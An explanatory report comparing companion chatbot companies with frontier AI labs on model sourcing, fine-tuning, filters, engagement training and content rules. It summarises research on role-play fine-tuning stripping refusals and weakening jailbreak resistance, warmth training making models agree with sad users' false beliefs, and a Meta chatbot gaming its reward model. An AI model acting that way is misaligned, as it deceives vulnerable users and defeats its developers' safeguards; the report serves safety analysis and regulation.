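# Safety practices at companion and character chatbot companies compared with frontier AI labs

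## The two kinds of company and how their products are built

A companion app is a chatbot that its maker sells as a friend, partner, confidant or role-play character. A general-purpose assistant is a chatbot that its maker sells for many tasks, such as answering questions, drafting letters and writing code. Both run on large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text how to continue a conversation plausibly, so much of their technology is alike. The two kinds of company differ mainly in who built each part of the product and who is responsible for that part when a conversation goes wrong.

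The best-known companion app is Character.AI. Its owner, Character Technologies, entered bankruptcy in October 2026, according to the company's *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Lee and Joseph's *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on character.AI* describes the app as a social media platform where people build bots for others to talk to. Chai and Chub AI also offer catalogues of characters. Replika, made by Luka, Inc., and Nomi, made by Glimpse.AI, are built more around a lasting relationship with a single companion that the user shapes. Nomi's users can set a companion's backstory, appearance, preferences and boundaries but cannot share it with anyone else, according to *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. Companies that make these apps can be very small, and Nomi reported a total of seven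 staff.

The other kind of company is the frontier lab, which trains its own models at or near the leading edge of capability. Examples are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini).

Meta and xAI fit neither group neatly. Meta trains the Llama models and runs a general assistant, Meta AI, but in September 2023 it also added 28 AI characters to Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, according to Sacra's investor research in *Meta's Distribution Advantage Over Character.AI*. xAI trains the Grok models and has offered animated companion characters in the Grok app since July 2025.

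Any definition of a companion app runs into borderline cases. Sciences Po's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC, a French university law clinic and the European consumer organisation, define companions by their features: memory, affective mirroring (giving the user's mood back to them), human-like design and constant availability. But ChatGPT also has memory and is always available. *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026), a survey report for eSafety, sorts products by how their makers market them, and concedes that the boundary is blurring. The clinic tested My AI, the chatbot inside Snapchat, as a companion, while the eSafety report counted it as an assistant. Marketing is the more usable criterion because it can be checked, but it doesn't show how people use a product.

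### The layers of a chat product

A chat product is a stack of parts, and a safeguard can sit in any of them.

The bottom layer is the base model, which a developer trains from scratch on a huge body of text. This stage, called pre-training, takes more money and computing power than any other. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text, including text no company would want to show a customer. Some developers keep the trained parameters private and sell access to the model. Others publish the parameters, which lets anyone download, run and modify the model. Models released this way are called open-weight.

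The next step is fine-tuning, which changes the model's parameters through further training on a smaller dataset to alter how it behaves. During fine-tuning, a model learns to answer questions helpfully and to refuse some of them, and it can also learn to flirt or stay in character. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI training, reports experiments in which fine-tuning a personality into a model worked better, and held up better under other changes, than steering the model's internal activity while it ran.

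The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the operator gives the model before the user's first message. It does not change the model's parameters. In an assistant, it might contain the date, the product's name and some rules of conduct. In a companion app, it also contains the character description, which another user may have written on a platform like Character.AI. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) lists friends, romantic partners and anime figures among the usual personas and calls them "highly affirming and sycophantic". The system prompt can also contain safety rules. After eSafety's reporting period, Nomi instructed every companion to reject sexual material involving children and encouragement of self-harm, using hidden text added to its "Boundaries" section. Such instructions take little time or money to add, but the model may not follow them.

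The model sits between two filters. The input filter checks what the user sends, either against a list of banned words or with a classifier, a second model that sorts text into categories such as "self-harm" or "allowed". A flagged message does not have to end the conversation; at Chai, it went to a different model trained to reply that the message was inappropriate. The output filter checks the chatbot's reply before the user sees it. Neither filter can replace the other. For example, a harmless message can lead to a harmful reply, which only the output filter can catch.

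The outermost layer is the account rules, which set who may sign up, at what age, and what gets a person banned. Six companion apps in the eSafety survey, including Chai, Chub AI, Nomi and Replika, had adults-only terms of use in March 2026. Claude was the only adults-only assistant among the nine that Herbert and colleagues list by name.

The table gives the usual division of control, for a companion company and for a frontier lab running its own assistant.

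| Layer | Companion company | Frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Often an outside developer | The lab |
| Fine-tuning | The company, sometimes on top of earlier tuning by outsiders | The lab |
| System prompt or character description | The company, together with whichever user wrote the character | The lab, with room for the user's own preferences |
| Input filter | The company, or a partner that hosts the model | The lab |
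| Output filter | The company, if it runs one | The lab |
| Account rules | The company | The lab |

Character.AI's founders wanted to build "personalized superintelligence", and the company at first trained its own base models, tuned them and ran the product. In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduces, it said that many more pre-trained models had since become available, and that it would use other companies' models more and put more resources into tuning and the product. By 2025 its then chief executive, Karandeep Anand, was telling *Wired* that it relied more than ever on open models such as DeepSeek and Meta's Llama, according to Futurism's *Billion Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI*. Cost was a motive, according to the bankruptcy papers. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), relaying the news site 404 Media, quotes the present chief executive, Colin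 Adams, listing the switch to tuning open-weight models among the ways the company cut its spending.

A company that calls its model proprietary may still rely on others for the base model or the filters around it. Nomi reported a proprietary model to eSafety but added that it does no pre-training, which implies that it builds on someone else's base model. Chai reported a proprietary model that an outside partner hosted and filtered. Chai said the partner checked users' messages but not the model's replies.

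eSafety takes a firm view of who is responsible. A company that uses its own model answers for everything, from the training data to the reply. A company that uses someone else's may not know what the model learned from, but it can still fine-tune the model and it can still filter both ends of the conversation, so the regulator holds it responsible for doing so. This seems right as a matter of engineering, since the upper layers are open to any operator whatever lies beneath. It is harder as a matter of staffing. A firm of seven people that takes over a model has to find out for itself what the model will do.

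OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also sell access to their models to other businesses, which write their own system prompts, choose the persona and run their own accounts. The lab still controls the base model, the fine-tuning and a usage policy. A companion app can therefore be a lab's customer. eSafety's report does not show how often this happens, because eSafety asked the four companies it questioned for the name and version of every model they used but published only the proportions of each type.

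### Who uses them, and for what

Character.AI is usually said to have 20 million monthly users. Anand gave that figure, along with average use of 80 minutes a day, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*, and the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) alleged "over 20 million" in a January 2026 complaint against the company. The latest figure, from Adams's sworn declaration of 13 October 2026, is about 12 million monthly users, who spend an average of about 120 minutes a day, as reported by Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*. The company began shutting under-18s out of open-ended chat (free conversation with a character) in October 2025, and it is unclear from the declaration whether either number dates from before or after that change. About 163 million people have been users at some point, according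 to a court filing on why the company would not notify them individually, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*.

Google's Gemini app grew from 650 million to 750 million active users, according to the law firm Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026). That is about sixty times Character.AI's latest count, though the two companies may define an active user differently.

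The best evidence on how people use the two kinds of product comes from the eSafety survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, conducted between 2 February and 4 March 2026, though it covers only children. It found that 79% had used an assistant or a companion at some time. 78% had used an assistant, and 70% had used ChatGPT. Only 8% had ever used a companion app, and the most used was Character.AI, at 5%. Companion use was higher among children with a diagnosed mental health condition, at 17%. It was also higher among teenagers who were not heterosexual (27%, from a group of only 96) than among those who were (8%).

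Among the children who had used either kind of product, 54% had done so for what eSafety first called "companion-type purposes" and later "personal" ones. The most common were getting advice about physical health and advice about what to do in a situation, at 33% each. Talking about feelings or challenges came to 22%, hanging out or chatting to 17%, and role-play to 12%. Among teenagers, 7% had used the products for flirting or dating. The category is broad enough to include a child who asks ChatGPT about a sprained ankle, so the 54% figure does not measure intimacy.

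Half of the assistant users had used an assistant for at least one of these purposes, and 45% of the companion users had used a companion for them. Assistant users were more likely to seek personal advice (46%, against 28% of companion users), while companion users were more likely to choose social uses such as role-play and flirting (43%, against 28% of assistant users). Similar shares had talked about feelings and challenges (20% of assistant users and 23% of companion users).

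Of all the children surveyed, 39% (half of 78%) had taken something personal to an assistant, about five times the share who had ever opened a companion app. Crisis handling and emotional dependence are therefore problems for labs as well as the companion industry, because most of the conversations happen with assistants. Companion apps probably account for a larger share of the risk than of the users, given the two hours a day spent on Character.AI and a user base that leans towards vulnerable children, but the survey was not designed to measure that.

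The survey has other weaknesses. It recruited children through their parents, from a commercial online panel rather than a random sample. The children reported their own behaviour, and Herbert and colleagues suspect that some hid their companion use out of embarrassment or to keep it from a parent. The breakdown of personal uses of companion apps rests on only 77 children and does not cover adults, who are the only permitted users of most of the companion apps compared here.

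### The eSafety notices and their limits

The main source on the inner workings of companion companies is the set of legal notices that eSafety issued to Chai, Character.AI, Chub AI and Nomi on 16 October 2025. The notices required each company to report how far it had met Australia's Basic Online Safety Expectations, a government statement of the reasonable steps that online services should take to keep people safe. eSafety asked about age checks, enforcement of the terms of service, staff, models and their training data, testing, and filters on prompts and replies. The answers cover July to September 2025 and describe the companies' worldwide operations unless marked otherwise.

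These answers are valuable because the companies were legally required to give them. Two of the four said they employ nobody dedicated to safety, which a company would be unlikely to disclose voluntarily.

But eSafety ran no technical tests. It relied on the companies' duty to answer truthfully, published summaries instead of the full replies, and withheld some details as sensitive. The report records whether a company had a tool and on which models, but does not assess whether the tool worked. It also counts models rather than conversations, so a filter missing from "half the models" might be missing from most conversations or almost none. eSafety did not publish the number of models behind each percentage, but the numbers look small. The percentages are consistent with as few as nine models at Chai and six at Nomi, in which case a single model would change a figure by 11 points at Chai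 or 17 at Nomi. The report also contradicts itself in at least one place. The share of Nomi's models with no self-harm check on their replies is 17% in the text but 83% in the description of the accompanying chart.

The answers are also more than a year old. Chub AI has since withdrawn from Australia, and the other three reported that they had made or planned changes. Replika received no notice in that round, so information about it comes from other regulators and outside testers.

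OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not receive these notices either, and no frontier lab has answered the same questions. The labs instead publish usage policies, descriptions of safeguards, and system cards, which accompany new models and report their tests and known risks. These often include measured results, which the eSafety report lacks, but each lab chooses what to measure and publish. If a system card does not mention moderation staff, readers can't tell how many the lab has, if any, whereas a zero in the eSafety report is a company's answer to a direct question. Researchers could avoid relying on these disclosures by sending the same messages to both kinds of product, but many tests cover only one kind. Sciences Po's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC, for example, tested Replika, Character.AI and My AI, but none of the labs' own assistants.

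## Where the models come from and what fine-tuning does to their safeguards

The regulator eSafety sorted the models used by the four companion companies it questioned into four types. A proprietary model is one that a company develops and trains only for its own use. A commercial baseline model is another developer's product in its original form, and a commercial fine-tuned model is such a product fine-tuned before its release. Community fine-tuned models come from members of open platforms such as Hugging Face, where people share models for reuse.

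The table gives the mix on 30 September 2025, as a share of each company's models.

| Company | Proprietary | Commercial baseline | Commercial fine-tuned | Community fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 33% | 0% | 52% | 15% |
| Chai | 44% | 22% | 33% | 0% |
| Nomi | 17% | 67% | 0% | 17% |
| Chub AI | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Chub AI had fine-tuned 56% of its community models again in-house.

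These shares count models, not conversations, and they include models that never write to a user, such as those for text-to-speech or safety checks. eSafety excluded 67% of Chai's models from its questions about replies because they did not produce text, images or video. The remaining third matches the share of Chai's models that were both proprietary and able to produce such output (three quarters of the 44% that were proprietary). So every model that wrote to Chai's users was apparently proprietary, although more than half of the models in Chai's row came from elsewhere.

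### How Character.AI and Replika changed models

Character.AI stopped trying to compete on base models in 2024, when its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, left for Google. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid $2.7 billion in cash for a non-exclusive licence to the technology Character.AI had at the time, according to AI Engineer's *Character.ai*. Google also hired about a fifth of the staff, according to Durán's *Character.ai quits AI model race after $4b Google deal*. In The Media Brain's *Interview with Character.AI CEO Karan Anand*, Anand, who became chief executive in 2025, called the deal "purely a backward-looking tech licensing deal" that would help Google improve its Gemini models.

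Dominic Perella, the interim chief executive after the founders left, gave cost as the reason for the change. "It got insanely expensive to train frontier models," he told the *Financial Times*, in an interview that Durán relays. He also described a split between staff who wanted to train the most advanced models possible and staff from consumer companies who saw the app quickly becoming popular. At first, the company kept "the flexibility to use our own or externally available LLMs", according to a company post quoted in CRN's *Google Gets Character.AI Co-founders In New Deal*.

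PipSqueak was one of the first new models Character.AI released after turning to open models such as Llama and DeepSeek. The company released it to millions of users after tests in which engagement held up, according to Blockchain.News' *Character.AI Enhances Engagement with New Open-Source Models*.

The in-house models that Character.AI was moving away from were a family called Kaiju. According to Blockchain.News's summary of the company's account, each Kaiju model went through several phases of safety training before release and could include a built-in classifier that rated the safety of the user's message. A built-in classifier does not carry over to another model, so a company that changes its base model has to train the classifier again or run a separate one.

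Replika's history is harder to document. Dewey, a blogger outside the company, inferred that the app had moved from an in-house model called CakeChat to OpenAI's GPT-2 and then to GPT-3. The Decoder states more definitely that Luka, Replika's maker, was an early OpenAI partner and used a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, which lets a business send text to a model on the developer's servers and get a reply. Luka then replaced that model with a GPT-2 model of up to 1.5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. Luka said it wanted to add features faster and have better control.

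The record after that is incomplete. According to PC Gamer, when Luka began filtering out sexual content in February 2023, its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, spoke of the risk of giving people access to "unfiltered models", but her remark does not identify the models. By 2025 Replika had replaced its models many times. Kuyda said in TBPN Digest's *Replika's Eugenia Kuyda on the GPT-4o deprecation backlash* (2025) that the biggest user revolts followed the biggest jumps between models, even when the new model was plainly more capable. A companion company therefore has a commercial reason to keep an old model in place, even one with known faults.

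### Why refusals can weaken in the next round of training

A model that comes with safeguards may lose them. After pre-training, a model can answer a request for bomb-making instructions by providing them. To prevent this, its developer fine-tunes it on examples of refusals to such requests until a refusal becomes the most probable response. The knowledge mostly stays in the parameters, but the model becomes much less likely to produce it.

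Suppose a companion company fine-tunes the same model on dialogue in a character's voice. At each step, the training procedure compares the model's predictions with an example reply and slightly adjusts the parameters to make that reply more probable. The model's refusals depend on the same parameters. If none of the new examples contains a refusal, the procedure does not measure whether refusals are becoming less likely. If the character in the examples goes along with whatever the other person wants, each adjustment may also make the model more compliant.

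Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, express the goal of fine-tuning as maximising

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the conversation so far and y is the reply. The reward r measures the behaviour the company wants, such as staying in character. KL measures how much the new model π differs from the original model π_ref, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalised. Neither term is specific to refusals. A company can protect refusals by including them in the reward, adding them to the training data, or penalising differences from the original model more heavily where they are dangerous.

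Researchers have known about the problem since at least 2023, when Qi and colleagues published *Fine-tuning aligned language models compromises safety, even when users do not intend to!* Zhao and colleagues cite it among the work showing that a small amount of harmful data can substantially weaken a model's safeguards, and that entirely harmless data can too. The second finding matters more for companion apps, because a company that only wants a livelier character may weaken the safeguards without knowing it.

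### What role-play training and warmth training do

Zhao and colleagues measured the effect for role-play. They started with Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, already tuned to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, and fine-tuned a separate copy for each of 95 characters using RoleBench, a public collection of role-play dialogue. They then gave each model harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each reply was a refusal.

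Before the role-play training, the model refused 98.5% of the requests. Afterwards, the 95 versions refused 74.8% on average. The training did improve their role-play, with an average score of 27.3, up from 19.6.

The loss also varied greatly with the character. The version trained as Freddy Krueger, the killer from the *Nightmare on Elm Street* films, refused 23.5% of harmful requests, and the version trained as Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%. The Stephen Hawking version refused 88.9% and the Queen Catherine version 94%. A company that tests only a few friendly characters could miss most of the problem.

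The experiment is limited evidence about commercial apps. Its models had at most 9 billion parameters, and AdvBench consists of blunt requests for plainly harmful things. It does not test whether a companion gradually comes to agree with a user's despair over several weeks. Companies such as Character.AI also serve many characters from one model through the system prompt, instead of training a model for each. In a separate test without further training, Zhao and colleagues found that adding a character profile and unsafe guidelines to the system prompt cut the refusal rate on another test set from 91.4% to 63.3%.

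Training a model to be warm has a different effect. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots, rewrote the chatbots' replies to sound warmer without changing their content, and fine-tuned five models on the result. Four were open-weight, including two versions of Llama, and the fifth was GPT-4o. They compared each warm model with its original on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

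The warm models made more mistakes on all four. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, and about 5 on each of the other two. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and the average increase was 7.4 points. The gap between warm and original models was 11.9 points when the user sounded sad, compared with 6.8 for the same questions with nothing personal added. When a user stated a false belief along with the question, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

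To check whether warmth was the cause, Ibrahim and colleagues also fine-tuned two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, terse style. Those models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better. Asking for warmth in the system prompt had a similar effect to fine-tuning for it, but smaller and less consistent. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that this is a problem for the labs as well as companion companies, since OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and Anthropic wants its models to have a "warm relationship" with users.

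The warm models, also tested on AdvBench, refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did. The training data probably explains why this differs from the role-play result. Ibrahim and colleagues changed the tone of an assistant's replies but kept the content, so refusals in the data would have remained refusals, while RoleBench teaches a model to reply as the character would. It seems that fine-tuning does not always weaken a model's refusals, so a company has to test whether it has. A model could also pass that test and still have become more likely to tell a sad person something false. Most companion companies' training data presumably combines elements of role-play and warmth, since their users want kind characters.

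### Training on chats and on engagement

Companion companies can get training data cheaply from their own users' chats. Sarah Wang, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which invested in Character.AI, wrote in 2023 of "a magical data feedback loop" between user engagement and the underlying model, according to Futurism. Every company that answered eSafety except Chub AI used both individual and collective chat histories for fine-tuning. Individual histories can make replies more personal for one user, while collective histories, which can include sexual conversations and conversations about self-harm, can shape the next model for everyone.

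The companies reported some screening of this material. Character.AI said it ran classifiers and language analysis over the fine-tuning data for all its models. Chai said it removed harmful content before training and used a "Family Friendly Score" to penalise toxic replies. Nomi reported using a classifier for child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) material and self-harm during training on human feedback. Chub AI did not train on user histories but had the weakest screening of its fine-tuning data. It checked for new CSEA material on only 11% of the models it tuned, and did not check for self-harm or pornography on any.

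Screening takes material out of the data, but the training target also matters. Chai has published unusually open accounts of its target. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe a system with three stages:

1. Chai fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters, on novels and other literature. Ordinary dialogue had made the replies bland.
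2. It trained a second, smaller model, called a reward model, to predict from a conversation whether a reply would keep the user engaged. In the most successful version, a reply counted as engaging if the user went on to send at least two more messages and did not press the button for a different reply.
3. For each turn, the chatbot generated four candidate replies, and the user saw the one with the highest predicted engagement.

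The company tested the system for thirty days on groups of at least 10,000 new users. The reward model made conversations 16.8% longer and raised the share of users still active on day 30 by 30.3%. A version that predicted only whether the conversation would continue made conversations 23.6% longer but improved retention by just 12.1%. Irvine and colleagues describe retention, rather than conversation length, as the goal that companies often want to maximise.

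The reward had no term for truth or harm. This version of the system did not change the chatbot's parameters, so it could not erase refusals the way fine-tuning can, but it could still select against them. If users tend to leave after a refusal, or press the button for another reply, the reward model will learn to score refusals low, and the system will usually choose a candidate reply that complies. Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether this happened.

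Chai chose its base models by the same standard. *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with three small open models, of 6 to 13 billion parameters, on Chai's users. Each small model alone produced less engagement than GPT-3.5, but a system that picked one of the three at random for every reply produced more engagement and better retention, with about a twentieth of the computation. The comparison did not cover safety, although the three models sharing a conversation could differ in what they refused.

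By January 2025 Chai, with a staff of 11, was deploying more than 100 models a week from outside developers and testing them on users in three to four hours, down from three to four weeks, according to Latent Space, a podcast on AI engineering. Later that year Chai trained its own 32-billion-parameter model for social interaction and again advertised the gain in engagement, according to a press release in 680 The Fan's *CHAI*.

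*The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023) reports that Chai trained its base model to give safe replies. Chai also screened each new character by running thousands of logged conversations through it, and discarded the character if a classifier flagged the replies. The paper reports that safety improved with major updates in June 2022, October 2022 and March 2023, but it measured safety by the fraction of words in conversations that appeared on a list of unsafe words. A chatbot that agrees that a user would be better off dead could score perfectly on that measure. The framework also has the base model "frequently retrained with recent user conversations", so any safety training has to survive many later rounds of retraining.

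Meta has done engagement training on a larger scale and with more safeguards. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, all built on Llama 3.1. Annotators chose the more engaging of two replies, and Meta trained the main reward model on their choices. Other models predicted whether a user would reply within ten minutes or give a thumbs up, and helped select training examples. Unlike Chai's 2023 system, Meta's used the reward to change the chatbot's parameters through reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring replies more likely.

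Of the eight versions Meta released after the chatbot's public launch in July 2024, seven raised engagement in week-long user tests, with a best gain of 19.4% among active users. In the version that failed, the reward model rated the new replies higher 70.7% of the time in real users' conversations, yet engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The chatbot had learned to score well with the reward model rather than to appeal to users. Meta's team then treated any rate above 65% as a warning sign. That rule helps Meta get the engagement it wants, but it does not limit engagement or check what produces it.

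Nie and colleagues say that they kept the safety standards of Llama 3.1. They mixed safety examples into two stages of training, and each version had to pass automatic tests and red-teaming before release. They also tried to remove false refusals (refusals of ordinary requests) and a "preachy" tone. Both are real faults in a chatbot, but a team judged on engagement has a reason to label more refusals as false.

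### Who has control after release

A lab that hosts its own model can change or withdraw it for everyone at once, though users' attachment to the model can make this harder to do. OpenAI moved to retire GPT-4o in August 2025 but brought it back after users protested, according to TBPN Digest.

The lab has similar power over a business that uses its model through an API, because it can cut off customers that break its usage policy. The customer can still change the model's behaviour to some extent. Ibrahim and colleagues used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service to make GPT-4o warmer but less accurate. However, a model tuned this way stays on OpenAI's servers, where OpenAI can test it or switch it off. It is unclear how often the labs use these powers against companion apps.

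With an open-weight model, the developer gives up most of this control on the day of release. The licence may forbid harmful uses, and the developer may be able to sue a company that breaks it. But the company runs its own copy on computers it owns or rents, so the developer cannot see the conversations, repair the model or turn it off. In practice, the developer relies on the deployer, the company that offers the model to users, to follow the licence. A member of the public had tuned each model before Chub AI used it, so at least one other party stood between the original developer and the company.

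Luka gained this kind of independence when it replaced GPT-3 with a GPT-2 model. It no longer needed OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI could no longer enforce its terms by cutting off access. This also benefited users, because a company with its own copy can keep a familiar companion running for as long as it likes. But if the model's developer publishes a safer version, users get it only when the company switches.

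### Can a deployer put the safeguards back?

A deployer can add its own safeguards to any model, so arguably none of this has to matter. eSafety holds companies responsible on that basis, and the research offers considerable support for the argument.

Zhao and colleagues developed a method for preserving a model's refusals during role-play training. They used system prompts to make two variants of the original model, one that plays the character and one that plays it under unsafe instructions. For each training example, they calculated how much more likely each variant was than the original to produce the reply, and marked the example as risky if the unsafe variant showed the larger increase. They then trained the model on all the examples by minimising L = L_CE + λ · L_KL, where L_CE is the ordinary training error, L_KL is a penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour on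 the risky examples, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

The table shows the share of harmful requests that three models refused, averaged over ten characters and three test sets.

| Model | Before role-play training | After ordinary training | After training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% |
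| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% |

The method recovered more than half of the loss in each case, and the characters were about as convincing as with ordinary training. It worked less well against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Llama 3 resisted 78.8% of them before role-play training, 46.1% after ordinary training and 62.5% after training with the penalty. Another method needs no retraining and instead adjusts the model's output as it writes. It brought refusals of ordinary harmful requests almost back to their original level but lost more than half of the improvement in role-play, which few companion companies would want.

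So a deployer can restore most of a model's refusals after fine-tuning if it measures the loss and has people who can correct it. Meta has such people, but the smaller companies in eSafety's survey mostly relied on simpler measures. Chub AI picked models that it believed were less likely to produce adult content and ran no checks on their replies. Nomi's hidden instruction is better than nothing, but it sits in the system prompt beside the user's description of the companion, and Zhao and colleagues found that text in the system prompt can also lower refusals.

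The other option is to use filters outside the model, which do not depend on how it was trained. They can catch explicit content and open talk of self-harm if the company runs them on every model that writes to users, which Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not do. They are much less useful against the faults that Ibrahim and colleagues found. A classifier for self-harm or sexual content would not flag a warm but wrong answer to a medical question, or a reply that agrees with a sad user's false belief. To fix those faults, the deployer has to test its model for accuracy with users who sound upset and then retrain it, which may make the companion a little less warm.

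## What the chatbots are allowed to say

Before a company can train or filter a chatbot, it has to decide what the chatbot may say. Companies publish these decisions in two kinds of document. Terms of service, community guidelines and usage policies set rules for how users and business customers may use the product. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish long descriptions of how they want their models to behave (OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution). The two can differ, because a company may let users ask for something that it has trained its model to refuse.

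The table compares the written rules of three companion companies and OpenAI. The Character.AI column is based on summaries of the company's 2026 Community Guidelines by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. The next column describes the terms of Nomi and Chub AI in October 2025, when eSafety served its notices. The last column combines OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, with the Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published in October.

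| Matter | Character.AI | Nomi and Chub AI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual role-play with adults | No explicit content | Nomi's terms referred to pornography; Chub AI's did not | No explicit erotica, except in artistic, scientific and similar contexts |
| Sexual role-play with minors | Banned; under-18s have no open-ended chat | Adults-only services; only Chub AI specifically banned generating CSEA material | Banned |
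| Self-harm | No promotion or encouragement | Nomi had no specific ban on instruction, Chub AI none on encouragement | No promotion or facilitation |
| Violence | No real-world violence; fiction allowed | Outside eSafety's questions | No threats or terrorism; no extreme gore, with the same exceptions as for erotica |
| Posing as professionals or real people | No medical or legal advice; no impersonation | Outside eSafety's questions | No claim to professional credentials; no confusing use of a likeness without consent |

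OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec several times. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the "red line" principles unchanged and the whole document similar in practice to the previous version. Mowshowitz also sees a widening contrast with Anthropic's constitution, which relies more on character and virtue and less on rules of action.

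### Sexual and romantic role-play

Character.AI's written rules for adults are about as strict as the labs'. It prohibits all sexually explicit content, pornography and nudity, according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content*. Users still encounter such material. eSafety found that Character.AI confirmed 3,164 user reports about pornography as breaches of its terms between July and September 2025. Chai confirmed 504, so its terms must also restrict pornography in some way, and Nomi received no such reports. These counts depend on how many people use each app and how readily they complain, so they can't show which app has the most explicit conversations.

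Romance, however, is part of what companion companies sell. When a tester for Sciences Po's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC asked Replika to be their girlfriend, it answered that it would love to and had thought of asking the same thing. The clinic nevertheless judged Replika's guardrails strong and was more worried that the app fosters dependency. Replika's rules on sex have also changed under pressure from users. Luka began filtering out sexual content in February 2023, then restored erotic role-play a month later for people who had signed up before February, Reuters reported.

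OpenAI's Model Spec ranks rules by who can override them. OpenAI put the ban on sexual content involving minors at the top level, where no instruction can change it, and the rule against erotica one level lower, where OpenAI can change it through its own system messages but developers and users cannot. OpenAI could therefore permit erotica on some accounts without changing the ban on sexual content involving minors.

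The rule also allows the model to discuss sex. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, and the model should write the story but leave out the explicit part. It should answer medical questions about sex directly. It may also translate or correct explicit text that the user supplies, as long as it adds nothing explicit, because the user already has the material. A novelist can get the model to write an explicit scene only if the model treats the artistic context as a sufficient reason.

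Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy prohibits sexually explicit content, including "erotic chats". Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI prohibits content created for pornography or sexual gratification, though Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons.

These rules cover minors both as fictional characters and as users. OpenAI refuses sexual content about a child even when the request is clearly for fiction, and offers a version without the sexual detail. Chub AI also had a rule about fictional children, and all 47 of the reports of child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) that it confirmed were about drawings that broke its terms.

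Nomi did not specifically prohibit people from using its service to generate CSEA material. Like the other three companies, though, it told eSafety that it considered such material unlawful or harmful. It also confirmed two reports of CSEA material as breaches, presumably under its general reference to unlawful material. The omission therefore didn't mean the material was allowed, but a specific rule tells users where the limit is and makes it harder for them to dispute a ban.

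OpenAI forbids sexual or violent role-play with minors and exposing them to graphic sexual content. Its principles for 13-to-17-year-olds, in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), also require the model to take extra care with romantic role-play. In August 2026 OpenAI added guidance on appropriate relational behaviour with teenagers, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The ban on sexual role-play seems to work better than some of OpenAI's other protections for teenagers. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* used more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched its teen mode that month, and found that ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play.

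Character.AI first moved users under 18 to a separate model with stricter limits, built to prevent romantic or suggestive replies, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*. In October 2025 it gave up on that approach and announced that it would end open-ended chat for minors, partly because regulators had asked what teenagers might encounter in those chats, Fortune (2025) reported.

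### Self-harm and violence

The written rules on self-harm are similar where they exist. Character.AI bans users from encouraging or glorifying suicide, eating disorders or self-harm, and also bans body shaming and extreme fitness content, according to ConductAtlas' *Wellbeing and Self-Harm Content Prohibition*. OpenAI bans promoting or facilitating suicide, eating disorders or self-harm, as well as promoting unhealthy dieting to minors. Google prohibits content that facilitates self-harm.

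Nomi's terms did not specifically ban instruction in self-harm or suicide, and Chub AI's did not specifically ban encouraging or promoting them. Chub AI also did not look for self-harm in users' messages or act on it.

A rule against encouraging self-harm is easy to apply to a message that urges someone to hurt themselves, but harder to apply to a companion that stays in character and gently agrees that life is not worth living. Anthropic partly addresses this problem in its constitution, under which Claude should direct users to emergency services or give basic safety information when there is a risk to life, whatever a business customer's instructions. A list of forbidden content would not require Claude to do this.

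Companies are more permissive about violence because so much fiction contains it. Character.AI bans the promotion or depiction of real-world violence, torture and terrorism but allows storytelling in these genres, according to ConductAtlas. OpenAI's Model Spec treats extreme gore like erotica, with the same exceptions.

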